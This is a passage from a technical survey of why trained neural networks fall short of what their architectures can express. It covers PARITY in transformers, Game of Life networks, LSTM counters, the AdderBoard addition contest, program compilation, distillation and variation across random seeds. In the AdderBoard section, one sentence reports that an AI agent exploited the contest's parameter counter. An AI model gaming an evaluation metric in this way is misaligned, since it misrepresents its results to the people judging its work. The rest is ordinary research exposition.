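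The difficulty disappears if the model can write out the parity of the first bit, then of the first two bits, and so on. Each step depends on only two bits, the latest parity and the next input bit. Sharpness stayed low even for inputs of around 300 bits. As with any written steps, though, a model that uses them is a different machine from one that must answer directly.

### Almost every long-string transformer ignores some inputs

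Average sensitivity doesn't show how sensitivity varies across strings, which matters in later work. In *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) count how many strings have each level of sensitivity and call these counts the sensitivity profile. For three bits, MAJORITY has two strings with sensitivity 0 and six with sensitivity 2, while FIRST has eight with sensitivity 1. They also require a margin, so a transformer recognises a function only if its output is at least $\xi$ when the answer is 1 and at most $-\xi$ when the answer is 0.

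They prove that if $\epsilon$ is positive, as in real software, no weights in a bounded range recognise a non-constant function once strings are long enough. This is because flipping a bit changes the output by at most a constant divided by the length $N$, while the margin requires a change of $2\xi$. Since no weights avoid this limit, it belongs to the capacity gap. But the constant can be enormous. With two layers and $\epsilon = 10^{-5}$, it contains the square of an amplification bound of about 100,000. The limit may not apply until strings have billions of bits, so it can't explain failures at length 100.

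With $\epsilon = 0$ there is no fixed bound on amplification, and the result is about almost all weights instead of all of them. Draw the weights uniformly from a bounded range. With probability 1, the resulting transformer has at least

$$N^{\frac{D-1}{2L} - 5}$$

strings of sensitivity zero at every sufficiently large length $N$, where $D$ is the number of entries in each vector and $L$ the number of layers. With 65 entries and two layers, that is $N^{11}$ strings.

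The proof uses the random bias that each layer adds just before normalising. Strong amplification requires all $D$ entries to be nearly equal, so $D - 1$ independent quantities must all be small. The probability that the standard deviation falls below $\eta$ is at most proportional to $\eta^{D-1}$. With 65 entries, halving $\eta$ divides this bound by $2^{64}$. For a given long string, the amplification is therefore very likely too weak to make up for the factor $1/N$, so that no flip moves the output across the margin.

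Almost every random transformer has many strings of sensitivity zero once the strings are long enough. PARITY and FIRST have none at any length, so the weights that recognise either function at all lengths have zero volume, and a random draw has no chance of hitting them. Only about 63% of all Boolean functions on long strings have at least one string of sensitivity zero, so this result isn't simply due to sensitive functions being rare among Boolean functions.

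For MAJORITY, about 84% of strings of length 101 have sensitivity zero, so the theorem doesn't exclude it. Kövér and colleagues conjecture that the set of weights that recognise MAJORITY has positive volume, and they cite as support that transformers learn it easily.

However, a lemma in their own proof seems to refute this. The lemma applies to any string chosen in advance, including one at each length whose vote is so close that flipping a single bit changes the majority. As the length grows, the probability that a random transformer gives the original and flipped strings nearly equal outputs tends to 1, and a transformer that does so fails on at least one of them. The weights that recognise MAJORITY at all lengths would then have zero volume too. The same reasoning applies to every function that still depends on its input at arbitrarily long lengths. If this reasoning is right, zero volume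 can't be what separates PARITY from functions that transformers learn.

### From random weights to trained weights

Kövér and colleagues' theorem is about weights drawn at random, although they describe functions without zero-sensitivity strings as provably unlearnable. Training often moves the weights towards a set with zero volume. In the two-weight network described earlier, the optimum is the curve $a|w| = 1$. A curve has no area, so a random start lies on it with probability zero, yet gradient flow reached it from three-quarters of starts when both weights had the same distribution.

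However, real training stops after finitely many steps, so it only gets close to the curve. That is good enough for that network, but not for PARITY at unlimited length, as Hahn and Rofin showed. If the starting weights have a continuous distribution and no training step maps a set of positive volume to one of zero volume, then after any finite number of steps the weights also have zero probability of landing in any given set of zero volume. Under those conditions, Kövér and colleagues' conclusion carries over to trained transformers.

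The only conclusion that carries over to a trained transformer is that it fails to recognise PARITY at some input length, which could be a thousand or a trillion. At any fixed length, weights that recognise PARITY with a little margin normally have a small region around them that also works. Calculating the volume of that region doesn't establish whether gradients lead training into it.

Kövér and colleagues connect the two through Bayesian learning, though they acknowledge that training is not exactly Bayesian inference. A Bayesian learner starts with a probability distribution over weights and updates it on the data. Weights that start with probability zero still have probability zero after the update.

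In their experiments, the results depended heavily on string length. With strings of 100 bits and 10,000 training examples, every transformer trained on FIRST or MAJORITY learned it perfectly, while those trained on PARITY did not reach the right sensitivity profile. At this length, then, FIRST behaved like MAJORITY in training, although the theorem groups it with PARITY. Average sensitivity predicts the observed grouping better than the theorem does. The gradient bounds for parities also predict it better, because FIRST correlates perfectly with one input bit and PARITY correlates with none.

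Chiang and Cholak found that transformers trained on FIRST with strings of length 10 did hardly better than chance at length 1,000, probably because the first position gets a smaller share of attention in longer strings. If its attention score is higher than the others by 5, it gets 94% of the attention among ten positions but only 13% among 1,000. Multiplying the scores by $\log n$, where $n$ is the string length, fixed the problem, although that changes the architecture.

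### Narrow teachers

Volume can also help explain why some functions are learnable. *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity* (Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues, 2026) starts from C-RASP, a small programming language whose programs translate into transformer weights. A C-RASP program can count how many positions so far meet a condition, and add or compare such counts. For example, it can recognise balanced parentheses by counting opening and closing ones and checking that closing ones never outnumber opening ones and that the totals match at the end.

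The learner in their theorem, called guess-and-check, draws every weight at random from a list of $Q$ values and starts again until the network gets all $N$ training examples right. Suppose a small network, the narrow teacher, runs the program. A wider network, the student, computes the same function if some of its weights copy the teacher's and certain others are zero, so that its spare entries don't interfere. The remaining weights can have any value, so if $M$ weights are copied or set to zero, a random draw succeeds with probability at least $Q^{-M}$.

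A network with an error rate above $\alpha$ fits $N$ random examples with probability at most $(1-\alpha)^N \le e^{-\alpha N}$. Once this is far below $Q^{-M}$, most draws that fit the examples are good ones. More precisely,

$$N \ge \frac{1}{\alpha}\left(M \ln Q + 3 \ln \frac{2}{\delta}\right)$$

examples are enough for an error rate below $\alpha$ with probability at least $1 - \delta$.

The bound is smaller because it counts only the constrained weights. For a student with $L$ layers and vectors of $d$ entries, the number of constrained weights grows like $Ld$, while the total number of weights grows like $Ld^2$. The program for balanced parentheses has seven operations and nine variables. Suppose its teacher has vectors of 20 entries (the theorem doesn't specify a small constant) and the student has seven layers and vectors of 1,000 entries. Then about 718,000 of the student's 42 million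 weights are constrained. With 16 bits per weight, $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the bound is about 80 million examples, compared with 4.7 billion if it included every weight.

This bounds the amount of data, not the computing time. In the same example, guess-and-check could need around $2^{11.5 \text{ million}}$ draws. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues report no experiments and prove nothing about gradient descent.

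The bound probably does not separate balanced parentheses from PARITY. Its general form covers any narrow teacher, whether or not it came from a C-RASP program. Chiang and Cholak's PARITY network without layer normalisation appears to qualify if the student gets the same positional encodings, since nearly all of its weights are 0, 1, −1 or −2. Guess-and-check would then learn PARITY from a number of examples that also grows like $Ld$. So a function can have a good bound of this kind even when gradient training fails to learn it.

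### Drawing weights without gradients

Guess-and-check draws random weights until a draw fits the training data. It was first used to study why training tends to find weights that also work on new inputs, out of all the weights that fit the training examples. Researchers widely believe that gradient-based training itself favours solutions that generalise, according to the survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022). *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* (Ping-yeh Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2023) tests this belief by replacing gradient training with guess-and-check and measuring how well the resulting weights do on other data. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues summarise the result as suggesting that the volume of good solutions may largely account for generalisation.

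A single threshold unit shows how this can happen. It outputs the sign of $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b$, where each input is $+1$ or $-1$. When the three weights are drawn independently from a normal distribution centred on zero, 10.8% of draws give the constant function that always outputs $+1$, and 4.4% give OR, which outputs $-1$ only when both inputs are $-1$. If the training examples are the three input pairs other than $(-1, -1)$, all labelled $+1$, only these two functions fit. Guess-and-check then returns the constant function 71% of the time, and gradient descent from zero weights, with the usual logistic loss, returns it every time. Here the architecture's map from weights to functions already favours the constant function, and the optimizer strengthens that bias.

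In *Is SGD a Bayesian Sampler? Well, Almost*, Mingard and colleagues (2021) compare how often stochastic gradient descent arrives at a given function with how often random sampling would produce it, among weights that fit the training data. They find that the two frequencies largely agree. If this holds generally, switching between ordinary optimizers should have little effect on which functions training finds, and changing the architecture should matter more.

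Guess-and-check is practical only on small problems. If random weights independently got each of 20 two-way labels right with probability ½, about one draw in a million would fit them all, and each further example would double the expected number of draws. Researchers are still studying whether the findings extend to larger networks. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) addresses this question theoretically, and *Deep lifts* (2026) claims in its subtitle that networks can generalise "even with the dumbest optimizer".

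These studies compare weights that already fit the training data, so they mostly concern estimation error. With PARITY, the difficulty is usually finding weights that fit at all. Scarce solutions in the architecture's weight space make this harder for every search method, though not equally, and don't add to the capacity gap. Random transformers have sensitivities close to zero, so guess-and-check would almost certainly never find PARITY at length 25, but 39 of Hahn and Rofin's gradient-trained transformers found it at that length.

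## Hand-built networks compared with trained ones

A trained network has a proven training gap if hand-written weights for the same architecture do better on the same data. Chiang and Cholak wrote weights for PARITY by hand, but the architecture they trained was slightly different. Other toy tasks give clearer examples of a gap.

### The Game of Life

Conway's Game of Life is a grid of cells, each alive or dead, that all update at once. A cell is alive at the next step if at most three of its eight neighbours are alive and the 3×3 patch around it, including the cell itself, contains at least three live cells. Springer and Kenyon (2020), in *It's Hard For Neural Networks to Learn the Game of Life*, wrote down 25 weights that carry out this rule exactly. Their network is convolutional, which means that it applies the same few weights (a filter) to the patch around every cell. If $N$ is the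 number of live neighbours and $c$ is 1 for a live cell and 0 for a dead one, the network computes

$$z = \text{ReLU}\big(\text{ReLU}(N + c - 2) - 10\,\text{ReLU}(N + \tfrac{c}{10} - 3)\big).$$

For a dead cell with three live neighbours, the inner units return 1 and 0, so $z = 1$. For a live cell with three live neighbours, they return 2 and 0.1, and $z$ is again 1. With four or more, the negative term outweighs the positive one and $z = 0$. A last unit turns $z$ into a probability within about two billionths of 0 or 1, and increasing that unit's weights can bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero. According to Springer and Kenyon, no ordinary ReLU network of this type with fewer layers or filters can implement the rule.

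They then trained 64 networks of this shape from random starting weights, using Adam and a million random boards. Practically every board was new, and only 512 patches exist, so a shortage of data can't explain failures. Three of the networks learned the rule. None of the deeper minimal networks learned to predict two or more steps ahead. For one step, the layers had to be three times as wide as necessary before more than half of the networks succeeded, and for two steps they had to be four times as wide. For three or more steps, even 24 times the necessary width wasn't enough.

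Since the best possible loss is zero, a failed run's entire loss is a training gap, which can be large. Some wider networks ended up predicting that every cell dies, with a loss well over 1, although a constant guess of ½ would have given a loss of only 0.69.

The three successes also show that training can reach the optimum. At a success rate of 3 in 64, someone who trains 64 networks and keeps the best one will find the exact rule about 95% of the time. If we count restarts as part of the training procedure, the one-step gap mostly disappears.

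Whether training succeeded depended heavily on the starting weights. Springer and Kenyon took starting weights that had led to a solution, flipped the sign of one at random and trained again. About 20% of these runs failed. When they instead flipped one sign in a finished solution, about 90% failed to recover, hardly better than training from new random weights.

They connect this to the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that a large network succeeds because it contains a small subnetwork with lucky starting weights. A network three times as wide as the minimal one has six 3×3 filters and three units that combine them, so it contains 45 overlapping copies of the minimal network. If each copy had an independent 3-in-64 chance of success, the wide network would succeed 88% of the time. Counting only three copies that share nothing gives 13%. The observed rate, somewhere above 50%, lies between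 the two. This makes the hypothesis plausible but doesn't test it, because the copies train together and share filters.

### Better boards and other activation functions

In the Game of Life, unlike in most tasks, the exact rule is optimal on every data distribution, so changing the training boards mostly changes how hard the rule is to find.

Springer and Kenyon drew the share of live cells on each board uniformly between 0 and 1. Only about 14% of cells are then alive one step later (ignoring the edges), so a network that predicts every cell will be dead is right 86% of the time. When they fixed the share at 0.35, 14% of minimal networks succeeded, about twice the rate at 0.4 and three times the rate at 0.3. They suspect that the best share is the one that leaves the most cells alive after a step, but the percentage left alive hardly varies over this range, from 34% at 0.3 to a peak of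 37% and then 36% at 0.4. The success rates are also based on few successes, perhaps 18 of 128 networks at 0.35, 9 at 0.4 and 6 at 0.3, so some of the spike may be chance.

Bibin and Dereventsov (2024), in *Data-Centric Approach to Constrained Machine Learning*, designed a single training board. They filled a quarter of it with informative patterns and mirrored that quarter in both directions, because the rule treats all neighbours alike. They compared it with fresh random boards, using minimal networks of 23 weights that omit the last unit. For one step with ReLU and Adam, the designed board made almost no difference, with success rates of 25% against 24%. (Both are far above 3 in 64, which shows how much the rate depends on details of the setup.)

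The designed board helped more clearly with two steps, especially when tanh, a smooth S-shaped function, replaced the first ReLU. It raised the success rate from 44% to 81% when the network applied the same 23 weights twice, and from 15% to 68% when each step had its own 23 weights. The 46-weight network can copy the 23-weight one, so its feasible set is at least as large, yet training succeeded less often. No minimal network learned three steps on any board. Bibin and Dereventsov picked the best of seven learning rates for each setting, which probably raised all these figures a little.

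Changing the activation function made a bigger difference. Ahmed and Davis (2026), in *It's Much Easier for Neural Networks to Learn Game of Life Dynamics*, kept the minimal layout but replaced ReLU. Plain ReLU failed in all 16 runs, which is unsurprising given a success rate of 3 in 64. Squaring and SiLU, a smooth relative of ReLU that dips slightly below zero, each succeeded in 15 of 16 runs. A quadratic with trainable coefficients succeeded in all 128.

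One reason may be that the layout is no longer minimal. Consider the quantity

$$\big(N + \tfrac{c}{2} - 3\big)^2.$$

In Conway's Game of Life, a cell's next state depends on its number of live neighbours, plus ½ if the cell itself is alive, minus 3. The square of this total is at most ¼ if the cell will be alive and at least 1 if it will be dead, so a squaring unit can apply the rule with one 3×3 filter, whereas ReLU needs two. Other activation functions that fall and then rise, such as SiLU, can do something similar. Networks that use these functions therefore have a spare filter when given the two that ReLU needs, and Springer and Kenyon had already found that spare filters help networks learn the rule.

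That can't be the full explanation. Ahmed and Davis also tried a ReLU that multiplies negative inputs by 0.25 instead of setting them to zero. This function never falls, so the network gets no spare filter, but training still succeeded in 59% of 128 runs. Its units can't die, which probably accounts for much of the improvement.

These replacements all change the architecture, so they don't shrink the ReLU network's training gap. But they show that two architectures with the same layout and the same best loss can have very different training gaps.

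### A perfect counter that the loss doesn't favour

The strings ab, aabb, aaabbb and so on form a language called $a^nb^n$. To predict where such a string ends, a network has to count. Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, built a network that counts perfectly and asked why training doesn't find it.

They used an LSTM, a network that reads one symbol at a time and carries a memory vector forward. Each memory entry follows

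$$c_t = f_t\, c_{t-1} + i_t\, g_t,$$

where the gates $f_t$ and $i_t$ lie between 0 and 1, and $g_t$ lies between −1 and 1. Lan and colleagues hold both gates at 1 and make $g_t$ equal to 1 for every *a* and −1 for every *b*. One entry then holds the number of unmatched *a*'s, and the string ends when it reaches zero. Their "golden" network has three memory entries and gives the correct probability for every next symbol.

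They also trained LSTMs of the same size in 3,360 configurations. The longest training string had 21 *a*'s. The best trained network was correct for strings with up to 72 *a*'s, but at 73 its counter had drifted so far that it predicted the end of the string one symbol too early.

This resembles the failures in the Game of Life, but the cause is different. The failed Life networks had a much higher training loss than the hand-built weights, so gradient descent had not found weights as good. Here, the best trained network had the same training loss as the golden network to three digits, 0.358 nats per symbol, and a network trained without early stopping reached 0.357. Gradient descent had therefore found weights with a training loss at least as good as the golden network's.

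A worse network can score better because the training sample is finite. In Lan and colleagues' data, each string has a 0.7 probability of continuing with another *a*. If the strings in the sample happen to continue 71% of the time, a network that outputs 0.71 has a lower training loss than one that outputs 0.7. This is estimation error, and more data would reduce it.

More data would do little for long strings. A string has 73 or more *a*'s with probability $0.7^{73}$, about five in a trillion, so a network's behavior on such strings barely affects even the population loss. The trained LSTM may therefore be very close to bounded-optimal for this distribution. Its failure at 73 matters only if the network is meant to work at every length, which a low loss does not require.

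A penalty on large weights, which many developers hope will give simpler, more general solutions, favours a less accurate network in this case. The golden network uses weights of 127 to hold its gates at 1. If the input to the gate $f_t$ were 5, the gate would be 0.993, and only 61% of a stored count would remain after 73 steps. The square of 127 is 16,129 and the square of 5 is 25, so a penalty on squared weights favours the counter that loses its count. Lan and colleagues found weights near the golden network with a lower penalised loss but worse accuracy, both for this penalty and for one on absolute values.

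But their results don't show that every such penalty fails. With the weakest squared penalty they tried, the lowest penalised loss around the best trained network was 42. A network whose weights are all zero guesses evenly among the three symbols and has a penalised loss of 1.10, so neither the golden nor the trained network was near the optimum of that objective. Weights of 40 would also hold the gates at 1 just as well in 64-bit arithmetic, with a tenth of the penalty.

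Lan and colleagues instead propose minimising description length, the number of bits needed to write down the network plus the number needed to encode the data with its predictions. They write every weight as a fraction, and simple fractions take few bits. For example, 127 takes about 19 bits and 0.837 takes 43, so the perfect counter's weights take few bits and finely tuned weights take many. The golden network scored about 3,920, while the lowest score around the trained one was about 5,880.

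The golden network scores better than a blank one under this objective if the data term covers the whole training set. Encoding 950 strings takes about 2,800 bits with the correct probabilities and 8,500 with even guesses, and the difference easily exceeds the number of bits needed to encode the golden network's weights.

Gradient descent can't minimise description length, because it jumps whenever a weight changes from one fraction to another. In earlier work from 2022, Lan and Katzir's group used evolutionary search instead and found networks that were correct on strings of any length. In the later study, Lan and colleagues examined only random two-dimensional slices of weight space around each network, and they acknowledge that a network with a shorter description and worse predictions could exist elsewhere.

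### The smallest transformer that can add

AdderBoard is a public contest, maintained by Dimitris Papailiopoulos, to build the smallest transformer that adds two ten-digit numbers. An entry must get at least 99% of 10,000 test sums right. It grew out of an experiment in which he asked two AI coding agents to train small adders. Claude Code produced one with 6,080 parameters and Codex one with 1,644. By April 2026, the smallest trained entry had 62 parameters and the smallest hand-coded one had 10.

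Others have claimed smaller networks. *MicroAdder* (Zarechnev, 2026) reports a trained transformer with 57 parameters that got all 10,010 test sums right. *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) reports that an AI agent designed a 5-parameter transformer without training it, and that this transformer passed AdderBoard's own test.

Addition needs so few parameters because every digit follows the same rule. Liu describes a simple construction in *181-parameter transformer-like models for 10-digit addition*. It finds the hundreds digit of 258 + 467, for example, by adding the two digits in each column and weighting the column sums by 1, 0.1 and 0.01. This gives $6 + 1.1 + 0.15 = 7.25$, whose integer part, 7, is the digit. Liu estimates that about ten parameters are enough, but the network he trained has 181. He notes that weights in the ratio 1:10:100 are hard to find by training, and that ReLU units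 can die.

(Liu expects his construction to be 99.5% accurate, but that appears to be the rate per digit. A carry that has to travel further than the three columns would spoil about 3.5% of complete sums, which is too many for AdderBoard. His network also uses convolution in place of attention.)

The ratio between the trained and hand-coded records depends partly on how small a network people and agents have managed to design by hand, so it doesn't measure the effect of training alone. Zarechnev compares his 57 parameters with hand-coded networks of 36 to 40 and attributes the ratio, 1.43, to gradient descent starting without the solution. The ratio rises to 5.7 against the hand-coded record of 10, and to 11.4 against Ganesan's 5, because people and agents found smaller designs, not because gradient descent got worse.

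None of these ratios measures a training gap, because the hand-coded and trained networks have different architectures. To measure one, someone would have to train the ten-parameter architecture from random initial weights and compare the result with the hand-coded version. Papailiopoulos writes that hand-coded networks can be smaller because gradient descent doesn't have to discover them. This is plausible, but the leaderboard doesn't test it.

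The parameter counts are also lenient. AdderBoard counts shared weights once and doesn't count fixed positional encodings. A designer can therefore build part of the solution into the architecture without adding to the count, for instance by choosing an encoding that repeats every 19 positions. Zarechnev's count of 57 parameters excludes ten numbers that he froze at chosen values. Paradigm's *About the Addition Competition* describes a rival contest whose rules count frozen parameters and most stored constants. Ganesan reports that an agent exploited the parameter counter in the session after the five-parameter design.

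One hand-coded entry with 36 parameters weights digits by powers of ten and uses 64-bit floating-point numbers. The same weights might not add ten-digit numbers correctly in 32-bit floating point, which represents every whole number exactly only up to about 17 million.

The record for the smallest trained network is weak evidence of what training can't do, because it fell about a hundredfold as people changed the wiring and the order of the training examples. A network with 57 parameters proves that 57 can be enough, but not that 56 are too few. Failed attempts don't prove that a smaller network is impossible either. For example, Zarechnev found that using one set of normalisation weights throughout the network failed with vectors of six entries but worked, after other changes, with five.

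### Compiling programs into weights

Writing weights by hand becomes laborious for longer algorithms. *ALTA* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2024) automates the work with a programming language and a compiler that turns programs into transformer weights. A program defines a few variables for each input position, specifies which positions each attention head copies from, and lists rules for updating the variables. The compiler encodes these rules in the ReLU network of a single layer, which the transformer applies repeatedly.

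Their PARITY program works from left to right. Every position starts with its own bit, and only the first is marked as done. In each layer, a position that isn't done checks its left neighbour. If the neighbour is done, the position adds the neighbour's bit to its own, modulo 2, and is marked as done. On the string 101, the positions end with 1, 1 and 0, and the final 0 is the parity of the string. The program avoids the fragility of Chiang and Cholak's two-layer network, but it needs $N - 1$ layers for $N$ bits, so it runs on a different machine from theirs.

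Shaw and colleagues use such programs to find out why training fails on a task that the architecture can express. They train again, this time giving the network the correct values of the program's variables after every layer. In some cases, the network then learns the algorithm, which means that the architecture and the examples were adequate and ordinary training failed because it provided only the final answers. In other cases, training still fails, which can point to a problem with the architecture, such as an unsuitable positional encoding.

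The training examples may be inadequate. Shaw and colleagues call a program minimal for a training set if removing any one of certain components would change its predictions on that set. They prove that if a program isn't minimal, the network compiled from it has weights that can change freely without affecting any training prediction, even if training also supplies the intermediate values.

Suppose no training string contains more than one 1. The PARITY program then never has to add 1 and 1. If we delete the rule for that case, the program still gets every training string right, but it answers 1 on the string 11, where the correct answer is 0. The training data therefore give no grounds for preferring the full program. Whether this counts as a training gap depends on the task. If strings with several ones occur in the data distribution but are missing from the sample, the loss on them is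 estimation error. If they never occur, both programs are bounded-optimal.

ALTA handles deterministic algorithms but not probabilistic predictions, so it can't supply reference weights for a task like predicting text, and nobody knows how to write such weights by hand either. For language models, a lower bound on the training gap has to come from other evidence, such as a better training run on the same architecture.

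It is also unclear which of the toy networks a language model resembles. Networks that predicted one step of the Game of Life usually succeeded once they had three times the necessary width, but this gave them more capacity than the task required, so their success may not mean that large language models have small training gaps. Larger language models have kept predicting text better than smaller ones, so the smaller ones evidently had no capacity to spare. In that respect, the smaller ones are more like the 25-weight network that failed 61 times out of 64.

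## The same architecture under different training

A second training run can reveal a training gap even when there are no hand-written weights to compare against. If procedure B reaches a lower loss than procedure A with the same architecture on the same task, A's training gap is at least the difference between the two losses. B may use extra data, hints or help from another network, as long as the final network has the same architecture and is evaluated on the same test.

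### Multiplying without written steps

In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with two layers of four heads to multiply two four-digit numbers and output the eight digits of the product, lowest digit first. The 80,800 training examples covered roughly one in a thousand of the possible products. When the examples contained only questions and answers, the network got about 1% of products right. It did no better on its training examples, so the problem was optimization rather than a shortage of data. It got about 81% of individual digits right, and 60 passes over the data didn't improve on that.

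The second procedure used examples that also contained the intermediate steps. After each pass over the data, Bai and colleagues deleted eight more tokens of these steps, until only the question and answer remained. After 13 passes, the network got all 1,000 test products right without writing any steps.

We can estimate the training gap of the first procedure from these figures. If a network's top choice for a digit is wrong, it gave the correct digit a probability of at most ½, so its loss on that digit is at least 0.69 nats. With 19% of digits wrong, the average loss is at least 0.13 nats per digit, assuming the network was given the correct earlier digits. The successful network always ranked the correct digit first, so scaling up its final outputs could bring its loss on the test products arbitrarily close to zero.

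The middle digits are the difficult ones. For 12 × 34, the units column gives 2 × 4 = 8. The tens column gives 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10, so we write 0 and carry 1, and the hundreds column gives 1 × 3 + 1 = 4. With four-digit numbers, the fourth digit from the right depends on ten digit products. Under the first procedure, the network soon learned the two rightmost digits and the leftmost one, and later the third from the right, but never the other four.

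In the successful network, first-layer heads attend to pairs of digits and store information about their products at earlier positions, where second-layer heads collect it. Bai and colleagues used this finding to design a third training procedure without any written working. It adds a loss term that trains second-layer heads to encode each column's total, such as the 10 in the example, and the network reached 99% accuracy. This term needs a small readout, which the network does not use to produce the answer.

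The failed network may be stuck in a local optimum, as Bai and colleagues describe it, but a long plateau would look the same. The training gap exists either way, because the number of steps is part of the procedure. More capacity didn't help, since a network with 12 layers of eight heads also got about 1% of products right under the first procedure. In the Game of Life, though, extra width often made training succeed.

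### Steps that the finished model still writes

Training on intermediate steps also makes parities learnable. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022), in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, study the parity of an unknown half of the input bits. They train a wide recurrent network, which reads one symbol at a time, to output the parities of pairs of relevant bits, then of groups of four, and so on up to the whole subset. The network receives the correct earlier parities during training and uses its own afterwards. They prove that the number of training steps needed grows only polynomially with the number of bits.

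Errors accumulate only slightly. For 16 relevant bits, the network outputs 15 parities. If each is wrong at most 0.1% of the time when the earlier ones are correct, the final answer is wrong at most 1.5% of the time.

The variance bound on gradients suggests that the steps help because each one combines only two earlier values. With 30 input bits there are 435 possible pairs, so the bound allows a signal of about 5% of $G$, compared with 3 parts in 100,000 for the parity of an arbitrary subset. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* proves that a one-layer transformer can learn all the steps in a single gradient update if training supplies the correct results of earlier steps. The layer represents bits as $+1$ and $-1$ and averages the two it attends to. A fixed function then maps an average of 0 to $-1$ and an average of $\pm 1$ to $+1$, which gives the product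 of the two bits.

Unlike the multiplication network, these models still write their steps when in use, which makes them larger machines. Written steps can also let a model solve a new task without further training. *How Transformers Learn Regular Language Recognition* (2025) describes a one-layer transformer trained on even pairs, the task of deciding whether the first and last symbols of a string match. For two bits, this is the same as computing their parity. If we drop the first bit, append the answer and run the model again, the final answer after enough rounds is the parity of the whole string. The transformer solves PARITY this way with the same weights it learned for even pairs.

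The parity proofs therefore change both the machine and the training, so training may account for only part of the improvement. A wide enough recurrent network could compute parity without the written steps by counting positions and flipping one stored bit whenever it reads a relevant 1. If it fails to learn this from answers alone, the failure is a training gap. The one-layer transformer is built to combine two bits per pass, so its failure to answer directly is probably largely a capacity gap.

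### Imitating a better network

An older way to change the training is distillation, in which one network learns to reproduce the outputs of another. Ba and Caruana (2013), in *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?*, tried it on the speech recordings of the TIMIT dataset. A network with one hidden layer of 400,000 ReLU units, trained on the correct labels, had a phoneme error rate of 23.6%, compared with 18.5% for an ensemble of nine deep convolutional networks. Training the shallow network on the ensemble's raw outputs instead of the labels lowered its error rate to 20.0%, without any new recordings.

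With 8,000 hidden units, the error rate fell from 23.1% to 21.6%. The student had an extra linear layer to speed up training, but that layer can be merged into the next layer's weights, so the label-trained network could have computed the same function.

On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, a shallow network trained on labels had an error rate of 21.8%, while one trained by distillation had an error rate of 14.2%. Both had one convolutional layer, but the distilled network also learned from a million extra unlabelled images. The comparison still shows a training gap, though part of it may be due to the additional data.

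Ba and Caruana conclude that learning and regularization procedures limited the shallow networks more than capacity did. The networks trained on labels began to overfit before they had learned an accurate function, which suggests estimation error. A teacher can help by smoothing over mislabelled examples and indicating how plausible each wrong answer is.

*Do Deep Convolutional Nets Really Need to be Deep and Convolutional?* (2016) found that distillation did not bring shallow students fully up to the level of their deep convolutional teachers on CIFAR-10, and concluded that depth and convolution are both necessary. Because distillation is only one training procedure, its failure is some evidence of a capacity gap but does not prove that the students could not do better with other weights.

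For language models, the advantage of distillation seems to be temporary. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, trained teachers and students with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. For a given student size, distillation gave a lower loss than ordinary training on text only up to a certain amount of computing or data, and this threshold was higher for larger students. Beyond it, ordinary training did at least as well. Distillation can therefore reveal a training gap in a briefly trained language model, but longer ordinary training can remove it. This doesn't show that either method ends near the best weights.

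A better teacher can also produce a worse student. Busbridge and colleagues attribute this to limits on what the student can express and how well it can be optimized. They call the effect a "capacity gap", which is a different use of the term. Imitation is a substitute objective, because a student that copied its teacher perfectly would copy the teacher's mistakes too.

### More practice with carrying

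Zarechnev changed the mix of training examples while developing his small adders. A version with 75 parameters learned addition from only about one in ten random seeds, the numbers that determine a run's random choices, such as its starting weights. His training data already included extra sums with long carries, which are otherwise very rare. A carry starts in the units column and passes through all ten only if the units digits sum to at least 10 and the digits in each of the other nine columns sum to exactly 9, which happens in about one random sum in two billion.

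Zarechnev then raised the setting for the share of these sums from 0.3 to 0.8 and changed how they were phased out. The old rule removed them whenever accuracy was high, but removing them made accuracy fall, so the rule repeatedly brought them back. The new rule followed a fixed schedule. All three seeds he tried then succeeded, which he describes as an improvement from about 10% to 100%.

If the true success rate were 10%, three successes in a row would happen one time in a thousand, so the improvement is probably real. But if the true rate were 40%, they would happen about one time in sixteen. Zarechnev also made both changes at once, so it isn't clear which one mattered. His report is self-published.

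The new runs used 74 parameters because he had replaced an ellipse that positions the digits with a circle. Every circle is an ellipse, so the 75-parameter network can express everything the 74-parameter one can. The larger network's failed runs therefore had a training gap, as its occasional successes had already shown. The new curriculum adds evidence that the choice and timing of examples caused many of the failures. It drops the extra carries before training ends, so the network still finishes on ordinary sums. In the graph connectivity experiments, by contrast, the researchers removed the hard graphs, which changed the task.

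### What an average over seeds hides

Two runs of the same procedure with different seeds can also serve as A and B. If 30 runs out of 100 reach a loss of 0 and the other 70 stay at 1, no run has the average loss of 0.7. The 30 successful runs prove that the architecture can do the task, so each of the other 70 has a training gap of 1.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found this kind of split when they trained small transformers from hundreds of seeds per size. The models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the results fell into a successful cluster and a failing one, whether the researchers measured accuracy or a continuous score based on the loss. The first successes appeared with three layers in one series of models and two heads per layer in another, at sizes well below those where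 most runs succeeded. With only a few runs per size, researchers could easily overestimate how large the network has to be, because if 5% of runs succeed, ten runs will all fail about 60% of the time.

However, the training data contained no 40-digit numbers. One-layer models added perfectly at the training lengths but failed at 40 digits, so a run in the failing cluster may have no training gap on its training distribution.

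In an experiment closer to practice, the same paper used Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with about half a billion parameters. Zhao and colleagues replaced the weights of its last attention layer and output layer with random ones, using 80 different seeds, and trained each copy on news text mixed with 10% multiple-choice questions. Some copies learned to answer in the required format and scored at least 25%, the level of random guessing, while others scored close to zero. The loss on the questions split the same way. The low-scoring copies evidently failed to learn something the architecture could learn. But the training loss also covered the news text, and Zhao and colleagues suggest that skills compete for space in small models. A copy that was bad at the questions might have been slightly better at the news, so its gap on the whole mixture could be smaller than its gap on the questions.

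### Optimizers that reach different solutions

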